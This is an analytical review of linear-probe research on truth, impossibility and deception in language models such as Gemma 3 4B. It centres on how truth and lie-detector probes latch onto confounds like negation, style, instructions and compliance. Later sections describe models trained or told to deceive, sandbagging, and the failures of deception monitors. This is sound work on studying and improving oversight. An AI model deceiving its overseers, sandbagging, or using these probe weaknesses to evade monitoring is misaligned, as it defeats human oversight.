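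- Does the paper show every layer, including any with an AUC well below 0.5?

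## What was measured in Gemma 3 4B

Lee published the study of Gemma 3 4B in two versions. In the first, from August 2026, Lee looked for a direction that separates coherent statements from contradictions and paradoxes. For the revision, Lee wrote a second set of sentences to test whether the model represents statements that could not be true differently from statements that happen to be false. Lee worked alone and calls the study exploratory. The sets are so small that a few sentences could change a result.

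### Coherent statements and paradoxes

The first version used 85 prompts from 17 families of philosophical examples, and the model had to pick one of four labels for each prompt. It picked the expected label 47 times (55.3%). It answered "paradox" 58 times, so at least 11 of those answers were wrong.

The accuracy figures given earlier for "coherent" against "not coherent" (82.4% ordinary, 67% balanced) imply that the model correctly classified only 7 of the 17 coherent prompts, but 63 of the other 68.

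A linear probe on the activations did better than the model's own answers, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 at layer 18, the best layer. The 12-point lead amounts to only about four of the 17 coherent prompts, since each counts for 2.9 percentage points of balanced accuracy. Unlike the model, the probe also had labelled examples to learn from and 35 layers to choose from.

Simple properties of the text explained little of the probe's score. A classifier that used only the token count had a balanced accuracy of 0.54, and classifiers based on word frequencies reached at most 0.52. No shuffle matched the real score in Lee's permutation test, so $P = 1/2{,}000 = 0.0005$, the smallest value possible with 1,999 shuffles. Multiplying by 35, the number of layers, gives 0.0175, still below the usual limit of 0.05. The labels are therefore related to something in the activations.

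The probe may have detected something other than coherence. Every coherent prompt was also a control, an ordinary statement that Lee included for comparison with the puzzles. A probe that detected plain, everyday sentences or the style of philosophical examples could have scored just as well. The permutation test cannot distinguish these possibilities, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with all of these properties at once. Separating them would require coherent prompts as strange or abstract as the paradoxes, and incoherent prompts as plain as the controls.

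Lee also plotted the activations along their first two principal components. At layer 12, the correlation between the first component and activation length was 0.99995. A single huge coordinate would explain such a close match. If one coordinate is near 10,000 and varies by several hundred, while the rest stay below 100, both the length and the first component follow that coordinate almost exactly. Lee repeated the analysis with every activation rescaled to length one and used the plots only as illustrations.

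The search for sparse autoencoder features in the first version was also only descriptive. Lee passed the layer-12 activations through a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder with 16,384 features and looked for those most selective for each of the four expected labels. Lee averaged each feature's logged value within each class, standardised the four averages, and kept features that had their highest average in the target class and were active on at least 5% of its prompts.

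Five percent of the 17 coherent prompts is less than one prompt, so a feature active on only one of them would qualify. If that feature was inactive on all other prompts, its four averages would be $(m, 0, 0, 0)$, and the first would standardise to $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, the highest value possible with four classes. A feature active on all 17 coherent prompts and nothing else would get the same value. Among 16,384 features, some will probably look selective by chance, and Lee reports no P values for them. Testing the chosen features on new prompts would show which ones are still selective.

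### Five forms of each topic

For the revision, Lee wrote 15 topics in five forms each, or 75 sentences. The examples below are invented.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Truth | Paris is a city in France. |
| Contingent falsehood | Paris is a city in Japan. |
| Improbable claim | Paris had no rain for a whole year. |
| Semantic anomaly | Paris is a city in Tuesday. |
| Necessary falsehood | Paris is larger than itself. |

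A contingent falsehood, such as the claim that Paris is in Japan, is false but could have been true, since people could have founded a city called Paris there. A necessary falsehood, such as the claim that Paris is larger than itself, would be false under any history of the world. A semantic anomaly is grammatical, but its parts do not combine into an ordinary meaning. Every topic occurs in all five forms, so a probe cannot separate the forms by topic alone.

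The model's answers did not distinguish false statements from impossible ones. It labelled 12 of the 15 contingent falsehoods "contradiction". This might be a loose use of the word, since "Paris is a city in Japan" does contradict what most people know. The answers alone suggest that the model treats ordinary falsehoods as contradictions, but the activations gave a different result.

### What an AUC of 0.20 means

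Lee first applied a truth probe, which separates true statements from contingent falsehoods, to the impossible statements. Its AUC was 0.93 for impossible against true statements and 0.20 for impossible against false ones. The second value is well below chance, so the probe ranks impossible and false statements in a fairly consistent order, although Lee describes the result as a failure to separate them. This leaves the question of which group the probe ranks as "truer".

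The answer depends on which class counts as positive and whether a high score means "true" or "false". If Lee used the same convention for both comparisons, two answers are possible.

| High score means | Positive class | AUC of 0.93 | AUC of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Impossible | Impossible statements look falser than true ones in 93% of comparisons | Impossible statements look falser than false ones in only 20% |
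| True | The true or false statement | True statements look truer than impossible ones in 93% of comparisons | False statements look truer than impossible ones in only 20% |

Both rows give the same order, with true statements at one end, false ones at the other and impossible ones in between. Impossible statements would look falser than false ones only if the convention changed between the two comparisons. That reading would also conflict with Lee's summary that necessary falsehoods are not extreme cases of contingent falsehood.

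The two AUCs can also be used to estimate roughly where the impossible statements lie between the true and false ones. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, an AUC of $A$ corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\,\sigma$ between the averages of two groups, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The average impossible statement would then be $2.09\sigma$ below the average true one and $1.19\sigma$ above the average false one, or a little over a third of the way from false to true. With the threshold halfway between true and false, about a third of the impossible statements would pass as true, so a truth probe of this kind would be unreliable for catching contradictions.

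These numbers come from only 15 impossible and 15 false statements. In the 225 comparisons between them, the impossible statement came out on the expected side about 45 times, which gives an AUC of 0.20. The comparisons are not independent, since each statement takes part in 15. Moving one impossible statement from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by up to 0.067. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.36, which does not account for how the probe would vary with different training sentences.

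The whole interval is below 0.5, but this doesn't show that the reversal is specific to truth. Yen's test with random directions showed that an arbitrary direction can easily score this low when two groups of sentences differ in many ways, as impossible and false sentences may well do. The position of the impossible statements may also change with depth. When Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on affirmative statements and applied them to negated ones, the AUCs were near zero in layers 4 to 10, but the reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

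### A separate direction for impossibility

Lee then fitted a probe to the difference between necessary and contingent falsehoods and tested it on topics held out from the fitting. Its AUC was 1.00. Balanced accuracy peaked at 0.97 at layer 15, which is what one error would give with 15 sentences of each kind. The corrected P value was 0.018. This matches the smallest value possible with 1,999 shuffles and 35 layers, 0.0175, so again it presumably means only that no shuffle did as well.

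A perfect score on 15 topics doesn't rule out failures on others. If the probe ranked the two kinds of falsehood in the wrong order on 18% of all possible topics, it would still get 15 random topics right about one time in twenty. The 15 topics are also not a random sample, because one person wrote them for this test.

The result is still hard to explain by the label the model was about to give. Suppose that it called every necessary falsehood a contradiction. It did the same with 12 of the 15 contingent falsehoods, so a probe that tracked only the label would tie on 80% of comparisons and be right on the other 20%. Counting ties as half, its AUC would be

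$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

The label alone can't produce an AUC of 1.00. The probe might still track how strongly the model leaned towards "contradiction", which can differ between two sentences with the same label. Comparing the probe's scores with the model's probability for that word would test this.

Lee also found that the impossibility direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. It partly overlapped a direction for semantic anomaly but remained distinguishable from it. An example with invented numbers shows how this fits the AUCs. Suppose true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and impossible ones (−0.3, 3). The direction from false to true is then (2, 0), and the direction from false to impossible is (0.7, 3). The cosine between them is 0.23, an angle of 77 degrees. Impossible statements are about a third of the way from false to true on the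 first axis and far from both on the second.

Near-orthogonality by itself is weak evidence that the model has two distinct concepts. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions have a typical cosine of about ±0.02, so most unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. Noise in the estimates also moves the cosine toward zero. Two estimates of the same direction from different samples would have a cosine of only about 0.5 if the random error in each were as large as the signal. A useful comparison would be the cosine between two impossibility directions, each fitted on a different half of the topics.

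The overlap with anomaly also has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose impossible, anomalous and ordinary sentences form three groups at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The directions from the ordinary sentences to the other two groups then have a cosine of 0.5, even though the impossible sentences are no closer to the anomalous ones than to the ordinary ones. If both directions start from the same comparison group, only a cosine clearly above 0.5 would show that impossible and anomalous sentences are especially close.

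Sparse autoencoder features selective for impossible statements were also active on anomalous sentences but rarely on contingent falsehoods. This further evidence that impossible statements lie close to anomalous ones does not depend on the choice of direction between groups, although it comes from the same 75 sentences and activations. Lee concludes that necessary falsehoods lie closer to semantic anomalies than to ordinary falsehoods in this model, but warns that this does not make impossible statements meaningless.

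### Impossible events in other small models

Research on descriptions of events points partly in the same direction. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, compared four kinds of sentence:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Probable | Someone chilled a drink using ice. |
| Improbable | Someone chilled a drink using snow. |
| Impossible | Someone chilled a drink using fire. |
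| Inconceivable | Someone chilled a drink using yesterday. |

They tested eleven models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, the largest with 13 billion parameters, but did not test Gemma 3. For each pair of categories, they computed a direction as the difference of means over minimal pairs at the final full stop, and chose the layer by cross-validation. To classify a new pair, they checked which of its sentences projected further along that direction. This task is easier than the one Lee's AUC measures, because the two sentences in a pair usually share a topic and most of their words, while an AUC also compares sentences on different topics.

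In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified sentences from other datasets about as well as the model's own sentence probabilities did, or much better. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy on even the hardest distinction, between improbable and impossible events. Smaller models did worse throughout. Gemma 3 4B has more than 2 billion parameters, so the distinctions Lee found are plausible for a model of its size.

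The other datasets tested whether the directions worked on kinds of sentence they were not fitted on. Lepori and colleagues fitted them on violations of physical law, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and tested them on biological ones, such as being born with two wings. They also tested pairs with misleading wording, such as "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", which is inconceivable but has closely related words, and "The scientific research was funded by the traveler", which is merely improbable. Sentence probabilities tended to favour the inconceivable sentence, but the directions did not. The directions also separated "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which a probe that detected only which words are present could not do, because both sentences contain the same words.

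Their directions also tracked how unsure people are. Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence onto three of the directions and fitted a logistic regression that predicted how many people would call the event possible. They made each prediction without using that event's own ratings. For Gemma 2 9B, some of the results were:

| Event | People who said "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
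|---|---|---|---|
| Staying awake for five hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Staying awake for five days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Staying awake for five years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| Cleaning a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The predictions from sentence probability hardly change between five hours and five years. The predictions from the directions fall steadily over that range, but less than the human judgements do.

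The two studies use "impossible" differently. Lepori and colleagues use it for events that break the laws of physics, such as chilling a drink with fire, which might be possible in a world with other laws. Lee uses it for necessary falsehoods, which could not be true under any laws. A self-contradiction might well fit what Lepori and colleagues call inconceivable, a scenario whose possibility cannot be judged in any world because of a basic semantic or conceptual error. In their models, the distinction between inconceivable events and the rest appeared first, in smaller models, in earlier layers and earlier in training, and the distinction between improbable and impossible events appeared last. Physically impossible events therefore seem to resemble unlikely ones, whereas Lee's impossible statements resemble anomalies. The difference in definitions may explain this apparent disagreement.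 Both findings would make sense if models separate claims that conflict with how the world works from claims whose parts do not fit together.

The distinction closest to Lee's, between impossible and inconceivable, has weaker evidence than the others. None of the additional datasets contained both categories, so Lepori and colleagues could test it only by cross-validation within the original set. There, the inconceivable sentences ended in something abstract, such as "a sigh" or "yesterday", and the impossible ones in a physical thing. The direction correlated with how easily people could picture a sentence and how strongly it made them think of physical objects or places. The researchers suggest that imagination may help people distinguish the two categories. A simpler possibility is that the direction partly measures whether the last noun is concrete.

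Only Lee's set includes ordinary truths and falsehoods alongside impossible events. A sentence like "Someone chilled a drink using snow" is neither true nor false unless we know who did it and when, so the event directions cannot show how a model represents factual error.

### Impossible questions in mathematics and code

Du and Hu studied questions that have no valid answer under formal rules in *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, or a Python command that treats the number 1 as text. Models often answer these questions anyway. Across eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated answerable from impossible questions before the model wrote anything. The AUC averaged 0.939, and the lowest for any model and dataset was 0.841.

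Before taking a difference of means, Du and Hu removed the 100 directions in which the answerable questions varied most, to try to take out shared topic and format. This helped only moderately, since the average AUC without it was 0.907. They also used an AUC that ignores the sign of the direction, so a value of 0.20 like Lee's would appear in their results as 0.80.

As in Lee's results, the activations carry a distinction that the answers often don't reflect. Du and Hu also tried to change models' responses by adding the direction. Their most rigorous test of this covered four models, including the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, and a rougher version covered 16.

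Their detection scores probably slightly overstate the evidence for a general concept of impossibility. The mathematics questions come from 16 categories, including division by zero and roots of negative numbers, and the code questions come from eight. The researchers split the questions at random within the answerable and unanswerable groups, so both halves contain the same categories. A probe could learn that a zero after a division sign, or a minus sign under a root, marks an impossible question. Holding out whole categories would show whether a direction learned from division by zero also detects a matrix with no inverse.

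### Wording explanations that remain

The most serious rival explanation for Lee's result is that the impossibility probe detects words that do not belong together. Many necessary falsehoods combine terms that exclude each other, like "square" and "circle" or "married" and "bachelor". Semantic anomalies also join words that do not fit, while a contingent falsehood like "Paris is a city in Japan" combines a city and a country in an ordinary way. A direction for ill-fitting words could therefore separate the two kinds of falsehood, overlap with anomaly and be unrelated to truth, as Lee found. Holding out topics does not exclude this explanation, because the same kind of clash recurs in every topic. The impossibility and anomaly directions remained distinguishable, which counts somewhat against it, but impossible and anomalous sentences may contain different kinds of clash.

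A related explanation is that the probe detects surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a word a lower probability. Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026), in *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, found that surprisal correlates with contradiction. If the last words of the necessary falsehoods had higher surprisal than those of the contingent ones, a probe could use that difference. The event study makes surprisal less likely to be the whole explanation, because its directions worked on sentences where probability would have given the wrong answer, but it used other models and mostly another kind of impossibility. A researcher could check this directly in Gemma 3 4B by comparing necessary and contingent falsehoods with equal surprisal. Lee's improbable claims offer another check, since a probe that detects surprisal should score them higher than plain truths.

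Small grammatical words could also reveal which sentences are self-contradictory. It is hard to write a self-contradiction without words like "itself", "both", "and" or "not", or without repeating a noun. Any repetition of the study should include a wording classifier tested on held-out topics, which could learn these words because they can recur across topics. Sentence length needs the same check, because the token-count result from the 85 prompts does not apply to a different set of sentences. If one person writes every sentence, their habits of phrasing can also recur in all 15 topics.

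The five forms also leave out necessary truths, such as "Every square has four sides". The impossibility probe might therefore respond to any statement that can be judged true or false from the meaning of its words. Adding necessary truths would test this, and some of them can contain the same clashing words as the falsehoods. The table shows how three candidate probes should score four such sentences.

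| The probe responds to | Every square has four sides. | Every square has three sides. | No square is a circle. | Paris is a city in Japan. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Words that exclude each other | Low | High | High | Low |
| Meaning alone settling the matter | High | High | High | Low |

Writing the same sentences about triangles ("Every triangle has three sides", "Every triangle has four sides") would reverse which number makes the sentence impossible, so the number alone would not identify the impossible sentence.

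## When a probe reads the wording instead of the truth

A confound is a property that correlates with truth in a set of statements, so a probe can score well by detecting it instead of truth. Matching the true and false sentences removes only the confounds the dataset's author thought of. To test whether a probe is detecting a confound, a researcher needs sentences in which the correlation is reversed. The simplest way to make such sentences is to add the word "not."

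### Negation

Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed even on negated versions of the sentences they were trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann discuss this failure in *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, whose title is their conclusion. They did not infer that models lack beliefs, and they regard whether models have them as largely an empirical question.

Either the models did not represent the truth of negated sentences, or they represented it along a different direction. Haller and colleagues tested this by fitting new probes on negated statements. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, negation did not lower the AUC of either a linear probe or a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. The model's activations therefore contained the information, but a classifier fitted on affirmative sentences had not found a direction that worked for both kinds.

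Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure geometrically. Let $\mu_{AT}$ and $\mu_{AF}$ be the average activations of true and false affirmative statements, and $\mu_{NT}$ and $\mu_{NF}$ those of true and false negated ones. In the form that Vicidomini uses, up to scale, the account has four directions:

$$t_A = \mu_{AT} - \mu_{AF}, \qquad t_N = \mu_{NT} - \mu_{NF}$$

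$$t_G = \tfrac12 (t_A + t_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac12 (t_A - t_N)$$

The affirmative direction is $t_A = t_G + t_P$ and the negated direction is $t_N = t_G - t_P$, where $t_G$ is the general direction and $t_P$ is the polarity direction. A probe fitted only on affirmative sentences therefore combines a part that works for every sentence with a part that reverses when the sentence contains "not".

The name "polarity direction" is a little misleading, because $t_P$ does not separate affirmative sentences from negated ones. Writing it out gives

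$$t_P = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_{AT} + \mu_{NF}) - (\mu_{AF} + \mu_{NT})\right]$$

The first bracket contains sentences like "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and the second contains sentences like "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So $t_P$ separates sentences whose key words belong together from those whose key words don't. It could reflect how familiar the combination of words is, or whether the claim is true before the model has taken "not" into account.

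In an example with invented numbers, the first coordinate carries truth and the second carries whether the key words belong together.

| Statement | Activation | Score along $t_A = (2, 3)$ | Score along $t_G = (2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 1.5) | 6.5 | 2 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −1.5) | −6.5 | −2 |
| Negated, true | (1, −1.5) | −2.5 | 2 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 1.5) | 2.5 | −2 |

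The affirmative direction ranks the affirmative sentences correctly and the negated ones in reverse, while the general direction ranks both correctly.

Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B follow this pattern. The affirmative direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.079 on negated facts, while the general direction reached 0.954 on them. The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are equally long, then $t_P$, the part that reverses under negation, is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$ and accounts for 71% of the squared length of $t_A$.

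This also explains why the leading direction of paired differences follows polarity in mixed data. If there are equal numbers of affirmative and negated pairs, and $t_A$ and $t_N$ are equally long, the leading direction is the longer of $t_G$ and $t_P$. $t_P$ is longer whenever the cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ is negative. Vicidomini's leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$.

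Fitting the probe on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences fixes this problem. The worked set already has this balance, so the difference of means over its 80 sentences is exactly $t_G$.

### Two labels that agree in training

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes the general problem of which negation is one case. Jayabahu built a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite value. With allies, the required answer is always the true bit, so a probe fitted on those trials gets the same labels whether the researcher wants it to detect the truth or the required answer. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement perfect aliasing.

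With rivals the two labels are opposites, so every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for one label is ranked wrongly for the other. For any fixed set of scores,

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{required answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters for playing the game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. The true bit was still readable at the last layer, where probes fitted on ally and rival trials together reached an AUC for truth of 1.000 on rival trials. Probes fitted only on ally trials averaged 0.006 on the same activations, but that low score alone doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The mixed probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

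The bit may have been readable only because the prompt stated it. In a second version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Jayabahu tested this in a Gemma 2 model instructed to deceive rivals. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This suggests that the probe can detect a computed value as well as a copied one.

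A good score on held-out data like its training data doesn't show which label a probe follows. In one comparison on a Llama model, Jayabahu used two probes that both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUC for truth of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

A score near zero does not mean that a probe ignores truth. Suppose a probe's score moves up or down by one point for truth and by two points for a confound:

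| | Confound present | Confound absent |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | −1 |
| False | 1 | −3 |

The AUC for truth depends on which cells the test includes.

| Cells in the test | AUC for truth |
|---|---|
| True with the confound, false without it | 1 |
| True without the confound, false with it | 0 |
| All four in equal numbers | 0.75 |
| Only the cells in one column | 1 |

This probe scores 0.75 on a balanced test, even though it responds twice as strongly to the confound as to truth. The test in which truth and the confound conflict shows which has the stronger effect. Comparing true and false statements within one column shows that the probe also responds to truth, so measuring both effects requires all four cells.

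### Resemblance to ordinary text

True statements in a test set may resemble the model's training text more than the false ones do. Haller and colleagues studied the related question of whether a model still separates true from false statements when both look unusual. They altered statements with typos, rearranged clauses and translations, and used perplexity to measure how unusual the results were. For OLMo, whose training text is public, altered versions with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in that text (a correlation of −0.69).

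Because they fitted new probes on each altered version, a lower AUC means that the activations themselves separated true from false less well. They summarised the loss as the slope of AUC against perplexity, in standardised units. These are the slopes for Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences:

| Model | Slope |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 |
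| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 |

Gemma 3 4B had the flattest slope of the ten models here, and its slopes on the three other datasets were also within about one margin of error of zero. This is encouraging for work on this model, but a slope can also be flat because the probe barely separated true from false statements to begin with. Haller and colleagues excluded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from their size comparison for this reason, since its AUC was only 0.59 on the unaltered sentences.

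Resemblance to training text doesn't explain all of Haller and colleagues' results. Translation sharply lowered the AUC in Llama 3.1 8B without measurably raising perplexity. They also used the original sentences to choose which layer to probe, then probed that same layer for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process a misspelt sentence, some of the lost separation might reappear in later layers.

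They offer no remedy and call for more research on robust representations. In practice, a researcher fitting a truth direction can write each true and false statement in the same range of wordings and report the AUC for each wording separately.

### Task format

A probe can also separate datasets by their layout. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed for types of reasoning rather than truth. They took deductive questions from one benchmark, inductive ones from a second and abductive ones (choosing the best explanation) from a third. A linear probe at layer 32 of the 40 in Qwen3-14B identified the type with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed whatever a regression could predict from the question's source, the number of answer options and the response length.

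Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format entirely explains the separation. The removal step can't support a conclusion that strong, because each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark, so source and type were the same label. Regressing out source subtracts each type's average activation, which leaves all three types with the same average. The best logistic regression then has weights of zero, whatever originally separated the types. A separate test fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. When they steered the model along the directions they had found, the effect did not differ significantly from that of random directions ($P = 0.286$).

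The 100% accuracy is still no evidence of distinct reasoning modes. Fixing this requires data in which each type of reasoning appears in several formats and each format contains several types. Truth probes have the same problem if all the true statements come from an encyclopaedia and all the false ones from a quiz, because no later correction can separate truth from source when the two always vary together.

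### Style, and the difference between deception and falsehood

Many recent probes aim to detect deception, which is different from falsehood. A statement is false if it conflicts with the facts, and deceptive if the speaker means to mislead. A model can say something false by mistake, and a model told to lie can give the right answer. In many datasets, "deceptive" just means the prompt told the model to lie.

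Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, fitted some probes of this kind on contrasting instructions to be honest or dishonest, and others on simple role-play. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested how well such probes work when the style changes, using the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters. In his main dataset, a system prompt tells the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The eight styles were pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic.

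| Training data | Test data | AUC, Gemma 3 4B | AUC, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Plain text | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Plain text | Eight styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Plain text and four styles | The same four styles | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Plain text and four styles | The other four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

In the 27-billion-parameter model, a change of style reduced the probe's performance from perfect to chance. The drop was smaller in the 4-billion model, from 0.998 to 0.759. Training on varied styles recovered most of the lost performance, even on styles that were not in the training data. Kumar concludes that the probe failed because its training data was too narrow, not because the model lacks a stable signal. The averages before and after cover different sets of styles, so the exact gain is uncertain, but differences between styles are unlikely to explain all of it.

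The stable signal may be the instruction to lie. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive in this dataset may not have been deceptive, because models sometimes answered correctly after being told not to. A probe with an AUC of 0.998 must rank those correct answers as deceptive too, or its score would be much lower. Adding styles does not fix this, because the instruction still determines every label.

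Kumar did rule out another explanation, that the probes were detecting the model's uncertainty about its next word, which might be higher when it lies. The correlation between probe scores and uncertainty never exceeded 0.454, and removing the part of the scores that uncertainty predicted lowered the AUC by at most 0.004.

His case against a single deception direction is weaker. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the first principal component had an AUC of only 0.661, while a probe using five components reached 0.981. But the first principal component isn't necessarily the direction that best separates the classes, and the probe that scored 0.998 was a single weighted sum, so it used only one direction.

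Other researchers have also found that deception probes depend heavily on their training prompts. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe spurious correlations and false alarms on honest responses. According to Jayabahu, they attribute 70.6% of the variance in AUC across about 2,000 probes to the pair of instructions used for fitting. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* covers probes fitted on role-play in five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On examples of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability, these probes had AUCs between 0.157 and 0.273, which means they usually scored sandbagged responses as less deceptive than honest ones.

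Some changes of wording affect a probe much less. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, asked the model whether its last message was a lie and fit a probe to the activations at its yes-or-no reply. When they asked whether the message was honest or truthful, median balanced accuracy across models fell only from 0.82 to 0.79. They kept the preceding conversations the same, so this test could not reveal a confound in those conversations.

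### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, made the most direct use of tests that set truth against a confound. They compared eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, so their smallest model has nearly seven times as many parameters as Gemma 3 4B. The probes come from Marks and Tegmark together with Bürger and colleagues, from Zou and colleagues (2023), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), Cundy and Gleave (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and Cooney and colleagues. All eight are linear and differ mainly in what separates their two training classes.

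| Probe | Difference between its two training classes |
|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger | True or false statements about cities and translations, with and without "not" |
| Zou | An instruction to be honest or untruthful, followed by the same true facts |
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | An instruction to be honest or dishonest, followed by the same true facts |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | A character who tells the truth or deceives |
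| Cooney | Honest or deceptive answers, read at the reply to "Did you lie?" |
| Cundy | A truthful or dishonest reply to the same prompt |
| MacDiarmid | "Yes" or "No" to "Are you a helpful AI?" |
| Goldowsky-Dill, self-description | "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" |

The researchers also adapted the Marks/Bürger probe to the chat format and built a new probe of their own.

The researchers first tested the probes on role-play. They gave each model 15 personas whose beliefs contradict established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician, and collected false answers to 1,486 questions. The true answers came from the same model responding as an ordinary assistant. In this "own prompt" test, a probe could reach a perfect score by recognising the persona's system prompt. In the "shared prompt" test, the researchers placed both answers after the persona's prompt,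 so a probe could no longer use the prompt to tell them apart.

Three smaller test sets each set truth against one confound:

- **Likelihood.** The model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points and most earlier answers are false. The false answer to the next question was more probable than the true one in all 100 pairs.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that her reply may agree or disagree with this. The true answer, 42, contradicts her belief.
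- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer "(13)" breaks the rule and the false answer "[11]" follows it. In other examples the prompt requires round brackets, so the type of bracket does not reveal the label.

These are the AUCs for truth on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
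| Marks/Bürger | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Marks/Bürger, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Zou | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Cooney | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Cundy | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
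| MacDiarmid | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

And on Gemma 3 27B, the closest relative of Gemma 3 4B in the study:

| Probe | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks/Bürger | 0.840 | 0.823 | 0.956 | 0.906 | 0.050 |
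| Marks/Bürger, chat format | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.836 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| Zou | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.870 | 0.601 | 0.000 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.370 | 0.179 | 0.074 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.872 | 0.751 | 0.471 | 0.974 | 0.113 |
| Cooney | 0.962 | 0.595 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.625 |
| Cundy | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| MacDiarmid | 0.178 | 0.116 | 0.558 | 0.995 | 0.492 |
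| Goldowsky-Dill, self-description | 0.360 | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.160 | 0.082 |
| New probe | 0.945 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.988 |

Compliance was the worst confound. On Llama, every earlier probe scored below chance on the compliance test except the self-description probe, which was reversed on other tests. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in this test set, so the Cundy probe's score of 0.032 for truth means it scored 0.968 for compliance. On Gemma 3 27B, the same kind of probe scored 0.989 for truth, so the confound depends on the model as well as the training data.

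The Marks/Bürger probe, the closest to the truth directions in small-model studies, did well on likelihood in both Llama and Gemma 3. Its training on negated statements may have helped, because false negated sentences are often more probable than true ones. Its training included nothing comparable for compliance, where it scored 0.070 and 0.050.

The likelihood test is easier to pass than it appears. In the example von Klinski and colleagues give, each question comes with a line stating the factually correct answer. A probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the reply agrees with that line, without using the model's own knowledge.

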